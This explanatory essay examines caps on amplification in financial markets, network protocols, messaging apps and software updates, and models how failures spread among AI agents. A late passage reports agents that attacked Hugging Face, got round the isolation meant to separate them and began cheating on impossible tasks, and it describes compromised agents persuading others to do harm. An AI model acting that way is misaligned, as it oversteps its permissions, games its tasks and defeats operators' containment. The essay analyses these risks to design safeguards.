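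The softer controls failed almost completely. The order set off 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed 18 at a time, and the trader did not have to scroll down to dismiss those that were not hard blocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, adds that two monitoring teams also missed the problem. One did not react to 284 alerts. The other's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension notices, and that team sent an email about the incident only 20 minutes after the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the order.

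The algorithm's slow pace helped more than the people did. It was instructed to spread the sale over the whole day, so it had sold only a small part of the order when the trader cancelled it after about 15 minutes. Knight's router had no such speed limit. This is an argument for limiting how fast AI agents can act as well as how much they can do in total, since a speed limit gives people time to notice an error that every other check has missed.

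### When the whole market stops

Order checks can stop a broker from sending an order by mistake, but exchanges also have halts because these checks cannot stop thousands of investors from selling on purpose.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010, involved both trading halts and order limits. An investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Futures are contracts to trade something later at a price agreed now. The program sold at a pace linked to recent trading volume, regardless of price. According to a joint investigation by the SEC and the CFTC, the U.S. regulators of securities and futures, high-speed traders bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and regained much of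 the loss within 20 minutes.

During the flash crash of May 2010, the Chicago exchange's system automatically paused futures trading for five seconds, which ended the fall in that market. When trading restarted, buyers had returned and prices began to recover. Individual shares had no automatic pause and kept falling for several minutes, some of them to a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The market-wide halt was not triggered because it then required a fall of at least 10%. Regulators responded to the crash by introducing price bands for individual shares.

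Those bands worked poorly on the morning of August 24, 2015. The market opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese shares, and US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Most of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at all times, need to know what a fund's holdings are worth. They became cautious when some of those holdings were paused, and several funds traded far below the value of what they owned. Each pause followed a sensible rule for one security, but together the pauses made related securities harder to price. The S&P 500 fell by only about 5%, which was too little to trigger the market-wide halt.

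The present market-wide halt came into use for the first time in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. It stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days, each time after a fall of 7%:

| Date in March 2020 | S&P 500 at the end of the day |
|---|---|
| 9 | Down 7.6% |
| 12 | Down 9.5% |
| 16 | Down 12.0% |
| 18 | Down 5.2% |

Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. But on three of the four days it closed below the level at which trading had halted. Investors were selling because the economy was closing down, and a 15-minute halt did not change that. Share prices were lowest on March 23, the day the Federal Reserve announced open-ended purchases of bonds. Nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

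### China's four-day experiment and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016 and dropped it after four trading days. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first day of trading, the index hit both thresholds. On January 7, it was down 5% less than 15 minutes after the opening. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in about a minute or two. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

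Traders who expect a halt may trigger it by rushing to sell first, which economists call the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing show that this can happen even if nobody panics. Their model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. This is safe enough while the market is open, because they can sell a few shares whenever prices fall. During a halt they can't sell, and bad enough news could wipe out anyone in debt. The optimists therefore repay all their debt before the halt, and the pessimists have to buy their shares.

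In an invented example, optimists have 60 of their own money and borrow another 30 to hold shares worth 90. Pessimists have 40, with 10 in shares and 30 lent to the optimists. When a halt begins, the optimists sell shares worth 30 to clear their debt, which leaves the pessimists with all 40 in shares. The pessimists agree to this only if shares look cheap to them, so their opinion sets the price at the halt, even if they own a small part of the market. Everyone expects this, so prices start to fall earlier and swing more as they approach the threshold for a halt, which makes them more likely to reach it.

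This mechanism resembles the forced selling that a leverage limit can cause, except that the approaching halt creates the pressure to repay. It fits China's experience well. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to fear being locked in until the next day. The index had fallen by more than 5% repeatedly in 2015, so traders knew that the rule would apply often. However, Chinese shares kept falling for weeks after the regulator dropped the rule. The halt probably sped up the selling on those two days, but was not the main reason for the decline.

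Other evidence is mixed. In *Trading strategies during circuit breakers and extreme market movements* (2004), Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz found that traders sped up on October 27, 1997, as the New York Stock Exchange neared the halt that closed it early. In Taiwan, where each share had a daily price limit, Cho, Russell and colleagues found in *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003) that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but they found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no such effect in Spain, in *On the magnet effect of price limits* (2007). A Spanish share that hits its limit goes into a short auction, so its owners can soon trade again.

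An industry working group that reviewed the US halts of March 2020 did not find a significant magnet effect either. The group included the exchanges that run the halts, so it was not neutral, but its finding agrees with the pattern elsewhere. Traders seem to rush to trade when the threshold is close and a halt would trap them for a long time. Chen and colleagues model a long halt, in which the market stays shut for the rest of the day. Their model leaves out faulty programs and missing buyers, which halts can help with, so it describes a drawback of halts without measuring their overall value.

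### What central bankers fear from AI traders

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech in Milan in November 2026 that few firms so far let generative AI trade on its own, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). He worried that when more firms do, many traders may react to news in the same way if they rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, and a shared flaw or a manipulated input could move them all at once. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that he also warned of self-learning programs that manipulate markets.

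In *Agents of change*, a June speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She suggested exploring market-wide guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the possibility of building public-policy aims into the agents' objectives. She presented both ideas as questions for research, and did not propose a threshold or say who would operate a kill switch.

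An ordinary halt is triggered by price moves and stops everyone from trading. A halt aimed at faulty AI would require knowing which orders came from AI agents and whether those agents were at fault. After the flash crash, investigators needed months to work out who had done what, but the price fall was visible within seconds, so there is good reason to keep prices as the trigger even if AI causes the trouble.

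Barr's other warning was about bank deposits, where no exchange can halt withdrawals. An agent that manages a customer's savings might notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or early signs of trouble at the bank, and move the money without being told to. If many agents do this together, a bank run could take minutes. In 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, making the transfers themselves. Limiting the size of each transfer would not help much, because each customer would be moving an ordinary amount that they were entitled to move. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞, 2026), Barr called for technical limits on what agents can do and for proof that the customer has agreed to a given action. Proof of consent would stop an agent that acts without permission, but it would not stop a run by agents whose customers had told them to protect their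 savings.

### Brunnermeier's case for a separate human market

Markus Brunnermeier, who co-developed the theory of funding and market liquidity, doubts that trading halts would work as well on AI traders as they have on people. His paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), starts from what he calls asymmetric understanding. AI systems have learned from a vast amount of human writing and may predict people well, but people may be unable to predict AI systems. He describes his policy ideas as speculative preparation for a bad scenario.

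Brunnermeier argues that a halt gives people time to work out what has happened and lets slower investors arrive and buy. Both benefits depend on people being able to understand the price move, because few will buy into a fall they cannot explain. AI traders could also exploit the halt rule. They might sell harder as the price nears the threshold, trigger a halt to shut out rivals, or take positions in advance for the auction that reopens the market. Human traders can attempt all of this too, but AI traders might do it faster and more precisely. Brunnermeier offers no evidence that any AI traders have done so.

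Brunnermeier is even more sceptical of a kill switch that turns off only the AI traders. Algorithms already provide most of the standing offers to buy and sell. Switching them off would remove those offers and leave other firms with half-finished hedges (positions that protect them against a loss elsewhere). Those firms could then face margin calls and be forced to sell. He calls the switch partly an illusion because a regulator may not dare to use it in a market that depends on AI traders.

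Brunnermeier's alternative is to split the market in advance. One venue would handle slow, simple orders from people, and another would handle fast trading by AI. If the fast venue failed, the regulator could shut it and let essential trading move to the slow one. The split would make it harder to match buyers and sellers every day, because each market would be smaller. Brunnermeier accepts this drawback and compares the arrangement to the watertight compartments of a ship. The slow venue would also keep human traders in practice so that they could take over.

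One weakness of the plan is that shares in the same company would trade in both venues, so a collapse in one would immediately raise doubts about the price in the other. People in the slow venue might then stop buying, as market makers did in August 2015 when they could not value the funds they traded. The slow venue would also have to be large enough in normal times to take on extra business in a crisis. Investors will not use it voluntarily if the fast venue offers better prices, so regulators would probably have to require or subsidise its use.

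Brunnermeier also considers requiring a person to approve trades above a certain size. A threshold set too high would let the agents act alone when it matters most, while one set too low would lead people to approve everything without looking, much as the Citigroup trader dismissed the warnings. A person who cannot understand a trade also has no basis for approving it. The requirement would settle who is liable without giving that person real control.

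### Experiments with AI traders

Researchers can test whether AI traders would move together. So far, they have done this by letting language models trade with one another in simulated markets.

*LLM Trading*, by Henning, Ojha and colleagues, tested language models in a well-known experiment where participants trade an asset whose true value they can calculate. Human traders regularly produce bubbles and crashes in it. Some of the markets contained only copies of one model, and others mixed several models. The models mostly kept the price near the true value, produced much smaller bubbles than people do, and varied less in their strategies. The fuller version of the study, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), found only a moderate gap between the best and worst performers and warned against using such markets as a stand-in for human ones.

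That is reassuring about bubbles but less so about crashes. Traders who all calculate the same correct value will keep a market calm as long as there is one to calculate. If the news is ambiguous or the shared calculation is wrong, fewer of them will take the other side because they vary so little.

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, tested the feedback between traders more directly. Each model's forecast affected the current price, and the price then affected everyone's next forecast. In some markets high forecasts pushed the price up, as with shares, and in others they pushed it down, as with farmers who plant more when they expect a good price. The models reproduced the broad difference that human experiments show, where the first kind of market is less stable than the second. They needed a memory of a few earlier rounds and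 a setting that made their answers more random. Even then they differed from one another less than people do.

In a third simulation, from *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), the traders used an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that real exchanges keep. Lopez-Lira gave the models different roles, such as buying undervalued shares or following trends, and found that they followed their instructions consistently. This suggests that traders with similar instructions could act alike even if they run on different models. It also suggests that giving traders different instructions could add variety to a market without waiting for new models.

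The type of AI also matters. Brunnermeier cites a comparison between language models and Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which action brings the highest reward. The Q-learning programs coordinated more closely, while the language models behaved in more varied and less predictable ways. Language models can be more varied than Q-learning programs and still less varied than people, so this result need not conflict with the experiments in which language models were too similar.

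None of these experiments tested a trading halt, and language models have improved a great deal since. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, is now building a simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In *Project Logos* (2026), language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and rule-based managers face the same conditions for comparison. The researchers want to know how the models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

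BIS's *Project Logos* aims, among other things, to study amplification under stress and test ways to change the agents' behaviour, according to its poster. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, with a working prototype and a report still to come. The project could show whether sharing a model leads agents to sell at the same time, and whether a constraint reduces this. It studies how managers allocate portfolios, so it may reveal less about trading collapses that happen within seconds.

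### Would a halt suit AI agents?

The record so far gives each layer a fairly clear range:

| Control | Failures it can catch | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Order checks at the broker | One firm's typing error or runaway program | Many firms that each send a reasonable order |
| Price bands for single shares | Sudden gaps when buyers briefly disappear | Slow declines, and confusion among related securities |
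| Market-wide halts | Disorder during a very large fall | Selling that has a lasting cause, and runs outside the exchange |

Order checks should work for AI agents with few changes, because they do not depend on anyone reacting quickly or understanding why an agent placed an order. They need a limit on the total as well as on each order, and a direct link to the system that sends the orders. This supports the weak claim, that caps make single accidents smaller, but it supports the strong claim only where one firm's accident could have brought down others.

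Halts are harder to transfer to AI agents. A 15-minute stop suits human investors, who can use it to read the news, find money and decide whether shares have become cheap. An AI agent could do the same in seconds. If a thousand agents use the same model, they may read the same news again and send the same orders when the market reopens. The five-second pause of 2010 worked on fast machines because other traders were willing to buy at the lower price, so its success depended more on variety among traders than on how long it lasted.

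A 15-minute halt may be too short to fix faulty agents. Knight's staff spent 45 minutes on a single misconfigured program and made the problem worse. A firm that rents its model from an outside provider might not be able to inspect it at all. In that case, the useful step would be to lower the limits on the agents' orders before trading resumes, then raise them gradually. Exchanges would have to announce this in advance, and traders might then rush to sell before the lower limits took effect.

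## What happened when networks and messaging services capped amplification?

Engineers have capped amplification more directly than financial regulators have, because they can count bytes, attempts and connections exactly and write the limit into the software. Their caps worked best where nearly every machine obeyed them and the limit weakened the process driving the growth. Other caps slowed computer worms and rumours without stopping them.

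### Three bytes out for every byte in

In a reflection attack, an attacker sends a server a small request with the victim's address forged as the return address, and the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. In February 2018, attackers used servers running memcached, a program that websites use to store data for quick access, in this way. Each byte they sent could produce up to 51,000 bytes of reply, and the code-sharing site GitHub received 1.35 terabits per second at the peak.

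QUIC, a newer protocol that carries a large share of web traffic, limits this amplification factor to 3. *RFC 9000*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for QUIC, allows a server to send only three bytes for each byte it has received until it has confirmed the client's address. The client has to pad its opening message to at least 1,200 bytes, so the server can reply with 3,600. The server lifts the limit once the client sends back something it could only have received at its claimed address. The limit applies again when the client changes address, as a phone does when it switches from wifi to mobile data. Otherwise an attacker could open a connection from its real address and then claim to have moved to the victim's.

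QUIC's designers first had to choose a unit for the limit. An earlier draft limited servers to three datagrams, the packets that carry QUIC data. In the IETF discussion thread *Handshake loss recovery interacts poorly with amplification attack defense* (2018), one participant objected that the limit should apply to bytes. Datagrams vary in size, and the number of bytes is what clogs a victim's connection.

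The cap slows some legitimate connections. A server proves its identity with a chain of certificates, and a long chain may not fit into 3,600 bytes. A server with 5,000 bytes to send must send 3,600, wait for an answer and then send the other 1,400. The wait adds a round trip to a handshake that QUIC can otherwise complete in one. *On the Interplay between TLS Certificates and QUIC Performance* (Nawrocki et al., 2022) examined more than a million web domains and found that 35% of server certificates were too large for the limit. It also found servers that sent more than the standard allows. Website owners can shorten or compress their certificates, but signatures that resist quantum computers will make them longer. One new standard uses signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common type today.

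The cap also created a new way for connections to fail. If part of the server's reply is lost and the server has used up its allowance, it can't send anything more, and the client may have nothing to send. Both would then wait forever, so the IETF requires the client to send another padded packet after a timeout, even if it has no new data.

With the limit in place, an attacker gains little by reflecting traffic off a QUIC server. Victims may not receive less unwanted traffic overall, because attackers can still use older protocols or flood a victim directly from thousands of hijacked machines.

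### Retries that keep a failure going

Software usually retries failed requests. This helps when the fault is temporary, but it adds work to a server that is failing from overload. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability engineering, gives an example with three layers of software above an overloaded database. Each layer makes up to four attempts, so a single click can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database. An AI agent that retries a failed task through a sub-agent, which itself retries a failing tool, would multiply its requests in the same way.

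Retries can also form a loop. Suppose a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which return a second later along with 10,100 new ones, so it rejects 200, and then 300. If the server crashes, its traffic moves to other servers and may crash them too. Removing the original excess may then not be enough to end the failure. Google describes a service that handles 10,000 requests a second when all its servers work. If only 10% of them were healthy, traffic would have to drop to about 1,000 requests a second before the service could recover.

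*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced a general framework for breakdowns like this, which continue after their original cause has gone. The risk often comes from running a system efficiently. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of common answers, answers 90% of requests, so the operator can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle, and rejected requests start to come back as retries.

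Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries kept more than half of them going, and engineers often had to turn away traffic to end them. One outage at IBM lasted more than three days. Over a decade, at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service were metastable failures. The researchers could only study incidents that companies chose to describe, so they could not tell from their sample how common such failures are among all outages.

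Capping the attempts per request only partly limits the load that retries add. In Google's *Handling Overload*, each request gets at most three attempts, so a badly overloaded data centre could still receive almost three times its original load. Google therefore adds a retry budget, which lets a client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. This lowers the worst case to 1.1 times the original load. In a stack of three layers, three attempts per layer can turn one request into up to 27, while a 10% budget per layer keeps the total to about 1.3 times the original load. Google also lets only the layer directly above the overloaded one retry, so that retries don't multiply across layers.

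The budget depends on how many of a client's requests are failing overall. Few requests fail in normal times, so the client can retry nearly all of them. When most requests fail, the same rule blocks most retries, and each request leads to only about 0.1 more on average. That keeps the branching ratio far below one even during a severe outage. However, the multipliers are worst-case calculations, and Google doesn't compare outages before and after it introduced the budget. The rule also lets some requests fail that another attempt would have saved.

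Rejecting a request takes some work too, so a server can become overloaded just by saying no. Google's answer is to make clients hold back their own traffic. Each client counts the requests it attempted in the last two minutes and how many of them the server accepted. It then drops new requests with this probability:

max(0, (requests − 2 × accepts) / (requests + 1))

A client that had made 1,000 attempts and had 300 accepted would drop about 40% of its new requests before they reached the network. Google reports that this works well in practice, and that even heavily overloaded servers reject only about one request for each one they process. Google controls the software on both sides, which helps because an outside client could ignore the formula.

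Google limits how much of a service each customer can use, but the limits can add up to more than the service's capacity, a weakness that also matters for AI agents. In one example, a service has 10,000 processors and allows Gmail and Calendar 4,000 each, Android 3,000 and the former social network Google+ 2,000. Those four limits alone add up to 13,000. Google assumes that customers won't all reach their limits at the same time, which is usually a safe assumption. But an event that raised demand from many customers at once could overload the service even if each stayed within its limit.

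### Worms and the machines without a limit

A computer worm copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected an estimated 75,000 machines within 30 minutes, which left people almost no time to respond.

In *Throttling Viruses* the previous month, Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, had proposed an automatic way to slow a virus's spread. He observed that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as quickly as possible, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it has contacted recently. He therefore limited only the rate of connections to new machines. When he applied this limit to records of web browsing, it left normal traffic unaffected.

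A limit of one new machine per second would hardly bother someone who is reading the news, but an average machine with Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses per second. In the worm's early phase, the number of infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds. If this growth is proportional to the average rate of attempts, the limit would have changed the doubling time as follows:

| Share of machines with the limit | Time for infections to double |
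|---|---|
| None | 8.5 seconds |
| 50% | 17 seconds |
| 90% | 85 seconds |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| All | 9 hours |

Limiting only some machines achieves little because the machines without the limit do nearly all the spreading. In more detailed models and simulations, limits on individual machines also slow a worm only in proportion to the number of machines that have them. Limits on backbone routers, the major junctions between networks, work much better, slowing a worm about as much as a limit on every machine they serve.

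Whether a worm dies out depends on how many addresses each infected machine tries in total. About 1 in 57,000 internet addresses belonged to a machine that the Slammer worm could infect. If each infected machine had been able to try only 50,000 addresses, it would have infected 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak would have shrunk. At one attempt per second, a machine tries 57,000 addresses in about 16 hours. Limiting every machine to that rate could therefore have stopped Slammer, but only if owners had cleaned infected machines in less time than that. If they had taken longer, the limit would have slowed the outbreak without stopping it.

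Mail servers and file-sharing programs legitimately contact many new machines, so a strict limit slows them down. In 2004 Microsoft added a related limit to Windows XP, which allowed a computer only ten unfinished outgoing connections at a time. File-sharing users complained about slow downloads, and some installed an unofficial patch that removed the limit. Microsoft dropped the limit from later versions of Windows. A worm that takes full control of a computer can also remove such a limit, which is another reason to put the limit on a router.

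### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp could impose a limit on nearly all its users because it controls the app. It originally let people forward a message to 256 chats at once, then cut the number to 20 and later to 5. The change followed mob killings in India that people linked to false rumours on the service. The limit works even though encryption prevents the company from reading messages, because the app only has to count chats.

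de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested the idea with a simulation. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, tracked about 784,000 different images and mapped which groups had members in common. They then released an imaginary rumour into each network. People who saw it had a certain probability of passing it on, and the researchers varied that probability and the number of groups each person could forward it to.

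The forwarding limit of 5 slowed a rumour by up to a factor of 100 compared with the limit of 256, so a rumour that would have spread in an hour might take a few days. But a very catchy rumour still reached the whole network. The study covers only public groups, while most WhatsApp conversations are private. Its model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to forward a message.

The five-chat limit did not stop the spread partly because each chat could be a large group. WhatsApp groups could have up to 256 members at the time, so a person who forwarded a rumour to five full groups could reach 1,280 people. If 1% of them forwarded it to five other full groups, each forwarder would create about 13 more. The rumour would die out only if fewer than 1 in 1,280 readers passed it on. Real groups are often smaller and share members, which reduces the audience, but a limit of five chats still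 allows a very large reach.

A forwarding cap that only slows a rumour can still limit its reach if people lose interest before it spreads widely. About 80% of the images that appeared in more than one group disappeared within two days. In the simulation with a limit of 5, a rumour that stayed interesting for 100 rounds still reached more than half of users, and one that lasted 150 rounds reached almost everyone. When de Freitas Melo and colleagues used real waiting times between posts, the rumour reached 60% of the Indian network in about 200 minutes but took more than two weeks to reach 80% of the Indonesian one. The same cap could therefore delay many rumours in Indonesia until people lost interest, but very few in India. The researchers suggested using the delay to identify a harmful message and turn off forwarding for it.

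WhatsApp's own figures are more favourable. The company said in 2020 that its earlier limits had reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide. In April of that year it added a rule that users could forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already passed through a chain of at least five forwards. Within weeks it reported a 70% drop in these "highly forwarded" messages. This rule is better than a single limit for all messages because it tightens as a message spreads and does not affect someone sharing a family photo. However, anyone who copies the text into a new message resets the count, so some of the 70% may be messages that kept spreading without the label. The figure also does not measure how many people saw each rumour, and the rule slows accurate health advice as much as hoaxes.

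In 2022, WhatsApp limited users to forwarding an already forwarded message to one group at a time, but it also raised the maximum group size to 1,024. A user could therefore send such a message to one full group and four individuals, reaching 1,028 people, not far below the 1,280 possible in 2019.

### CrowdStrike and staged updates

A staged rollout caps how many machines receive a software update until the supplier has seen how it works on the first ones. The security company CrowdStrike did not use one for the update it sent to Windows computers on July 19, 2024. The faulty update was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

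The update required the program on customers' machines to check 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024) reports that an automatic checker had approved the defective file.

CrowdStrike already released its larger updates in stages. Its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains that new versions of the program went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file was Rapid Response Content, a different type of update that helps the program deal with new threats and did not go through those stages. Knight Capital's unconnected position limit left a similar gap.

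Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again at every restart before they could download a correction, so technicians had to fix them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of machines were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of these machines and waited two hours, about 80,000 would have crashed. That would still have been a serious accident, but suddenly losing contact with so many machines would have given the company a clear reason to stop. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes the deployment stages and acceptance checks the company has since added. Staging works only if the first machines resemble the rest and the fault shows up quickly, so a bug that appears only on the last day of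 the month could pass through every stage.

A cap on what each machine could do would not have helped, because each machine received one file and crashed. Staging addresses the common shock, since one supplier's mistake no longer reaches all its customers at once. It could also prevent some of the metastable failures described earlier. About 45% of the triggers in the incidents Huang and colleagues studied were engineers' errors, such as faulty code or settings, and hidden bugs.

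The drawback is that machines at the back of the queue remain open to attack while they wait for a security patch. The patch itself can also help attackers, who compare the old and new code to find the weakness. Microsoft patched the flaw behind the WannaCry worm in March 2017, two months before the worm struck, yet WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers, many of whose owners had not installed the patch.

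An invented example shows when delaying an update is worthwhile. A supplier serves a million machines, and 1 in 1,000 of its updates crashes every machine it reaches. If every machine gets updates at the same time, they crash an average of 1,000 machines each. If 1% of machines get each update an hour early, and the supplier always notices a bad one in that time, the average drops to 10. On an ordinary day, attackers might break into 0.01% of unpatched machines, so the hour's delay allows about 4 break-ins and is clearly worthwhile. But if a worm is taking over 5% of unpatched machines every hour, the delay allows almost 50,000 break-ins, and the supplier should release the patch to every machine immediately. This comparison treats a crash and a break-in as equally bad, although a break-in that leaks data may be much worse.

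CrowdStrike's accident is a reason not to exempt urgent updates from staging altogether. The faulty file went out through the route that the company kept fast for such updates, and the fault appeared as soon as a machine loaded the file. Even a ten-minute trial on a small number of machines would probably have caught it.

### What makes a technical cap work

Three conditions helped these caps succeed: a quantity that software can count, a point that all the traffic has to pass, and wide adoption.

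| Cap | What it counts | Where it applies | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUIC's limit | Bytes sent per byte received | Each server | Everyone who writes QUIC server software |
| Retry budget | Retries as a share of requests | Each client program | The company that runs the service, if it also writes the clients |
| Worm throttle | New machines contacted per second | Each computer, or a router | Nearly every owner, or a few network operators |
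| Forwarding limit | Chats per forward | The messaging app | One company |
| Staged rollout | Machines per stage | The supplier's update system | One supplier |

Software can apply a cap by counting, without deciding whether anyone means harm. A QUIC server, for example, doesn't need to recognise an attacker. But the count has to correspond fairly closely to the harm. Google found that requests per second were a poor measure of server load, because some requests take far more work than others, and it now mostly measures processor time. WhatsApp's limit has the same problem because it counts chats, and a chat can contain one person or a thousand. The actions of AI agents vary even more, from reading a calendar to deleting a database.

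A limit enforced at a point that all traffic must pass through doesn't rely on each user or machine, but it has to cover every route. People could get around WhatsApp's forwarding count by copying text, and CrowdStrike's fast updates bypassed its staged rollout. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to such a point may be the services that connect them to their models and tools.

Adoption depends partly on who benefits. Google has good reason to use retry budgets because they protect its own servers. Caps that mostly protect third parties, as QUIC's does, often spread slowly. For example, network operators could prevent reflection attacks by blocking packets with forged addresses, which the IETF recommended in 2000. Many still don't, because they would pay for the filters while other networks received most of the benefit. QUIC's designers avoided this problem by writing the limit into the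 protocol before it became popular, so no one had to replace older software.

A cap can meet all three conditions and still be too loose. WhatsApp had a number to count, a single app in which to enforce the cap, and nearly universal adoption. But with a limit of five chats, each person who forwarded a catchy rumour could still prompt more than one other person to forward it. Google's retry budget keeps the equivalent number near 0.1.

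## When does limiting each agent lower the risk of the whole?

A limit on each agent lowers the risk of the whole system if it keeps each failure from causing, on average, more than one other failure, or if it reduces the harm each agent does when all of them fail together. A limit that only makes the first accident smaller can leave the total damage almost unchanged.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from three incidents that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. Nagaraj and Lee offer a mathematical theory of why, covering failures that spread, agents that respond to one another, and shocks that hit every agent at once. Their parameters are illustrative, and they consider estimating real ones an unsolved problem, partly because a company may have had only one system-wide failure, or none.

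### The outbreak threshold

In the simplest version of the theory, shared tools, passwords and files connect many agents at random. If agents have 10 contacts on average and pass a problem to each contact with 15% probability, the branching ratio *b* is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5.

When *b* is below 1, the outbreak dies out. At *b* = 0.9, one compromised agent leads to a total of about 10, whether the system has ten thousand agents or a million. When *b* is above 1, an outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of agents it hasn't already reached. The share *S* of all agents that a large outbreak reaches is the solution of

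*S* = 1 − e^(−*bS*)

If a share *S* of agents is compromised, an agent has on average *bS* contacts that would pass the problem to it, and the chance of having none is e^(−*bS*). That chance must equal the share of agents that escape, so 1 − *S* = e^(−*bS*). At *b* = 1.5, *S* is about 58%. A problem that starts at a random agent has a 58% chance of causing an outbreak of this size, and otherwise it dies out after reaching a few agents.

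A small cut in the branching ratio matters much more near 1 than far above it:

| Branching ratio before a 10% cut | Share reached before | Share reached after |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 94% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 47% |
| 1.1 | 18% | No large outbreak |

The same cap can therefore be nearly useless in one system and decisive in another. Staying just below the threshold is also risky, because an attacker can raise a ratio of 0.9 to 1 by making a problem spread about 11% more easily, but would have to double a ratio of 0.5.

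A cap lowers the branching ratio only if it limits something that helps the problem spread. For example, a limit on how many agents each agent may write to will slow a false instruction that travels through messages, but a limit on the size of payments won't.

Such a cap can work even if it affects few agents. Suppose 90% of agents have 2 contacts, 10% have 20, and each contact passes a problem on with a probability of 0.15. The average agent has 3.8 contacts, which suggests a safe branching ratio of 0.57. But a problem is more likely to reach the busy agents, because they have more connections, and each of them then exposes 19 others, so the actual ratio is about 1.6. A cap of 8 contacts would restrict only the busy 10% and lower the ratio to about 0.4, even if the other agents replaced the contacts they lost.

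### Segments and starting points

Segmentation divides the agents into groups that have no contact with one another. With five equal segments and a branching ratio of 1.5 inside each, a problem that starts in one place can reach 58% of its own segment, or about 12% of all agents.

But if the problem starts in all five segments, it can reach 58% of each and so 58% of the whole, the same as without segmentation. Segmentation therefore helps against a deliberate attack only if the attacker can't get into many segments at once. A common shock, such as a faulty update to a shared model, can also start problems in every segment at once without an attacker.

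The 12% figure applies if agents keep as many contacts as before, all inside their own segment. If segmentation instead removes the connections between segments, each agent keeps only a fifth of its contacts, and the ratio drops from 1.5 to 0.3, which is too low for a large outbreak in any segment. Nagaraj and Lee use the first, pessimistic assumption in their static model and the second, optimistic one in their model of events over time. In practice, the result depends on whether agents still need the same number of partners to do their work.

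Isolation between segments can also fail. Redwood Research reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a shared channel. It also reports that many of them had started looking for ways to cheat after receiving impossible tasks.

Agents that exchange text can spread a problem without breaking into anything. A compromised agent can give another a plausible reason to do something harmful, and the second agent then acts with its own valid permissions. Nagaraj and Lee give persuasion its own branching ratio and add it to the technical one. If the technical ratio is 0.8 and the persuasive one is 0.4, each looks safe because it is below 1, but their sum is 1.2, and a large outbreak reaches 31% of agents.

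The two ratios should be added only if an agent that has been persuaded to do something harmful then spreads the problem by both routes. If it can only persuade others, only the larger ratio matters, and 0.8 is safe. Nagaraj and Lee think that agents in a shared workspace usually spread it both ways, because the harmful action is often to write something that other agents will read. Separating networks and passwords doesn't prevent persuasion, so a company would also have to limit which agents can write to which.

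### How cheating spreads between agents

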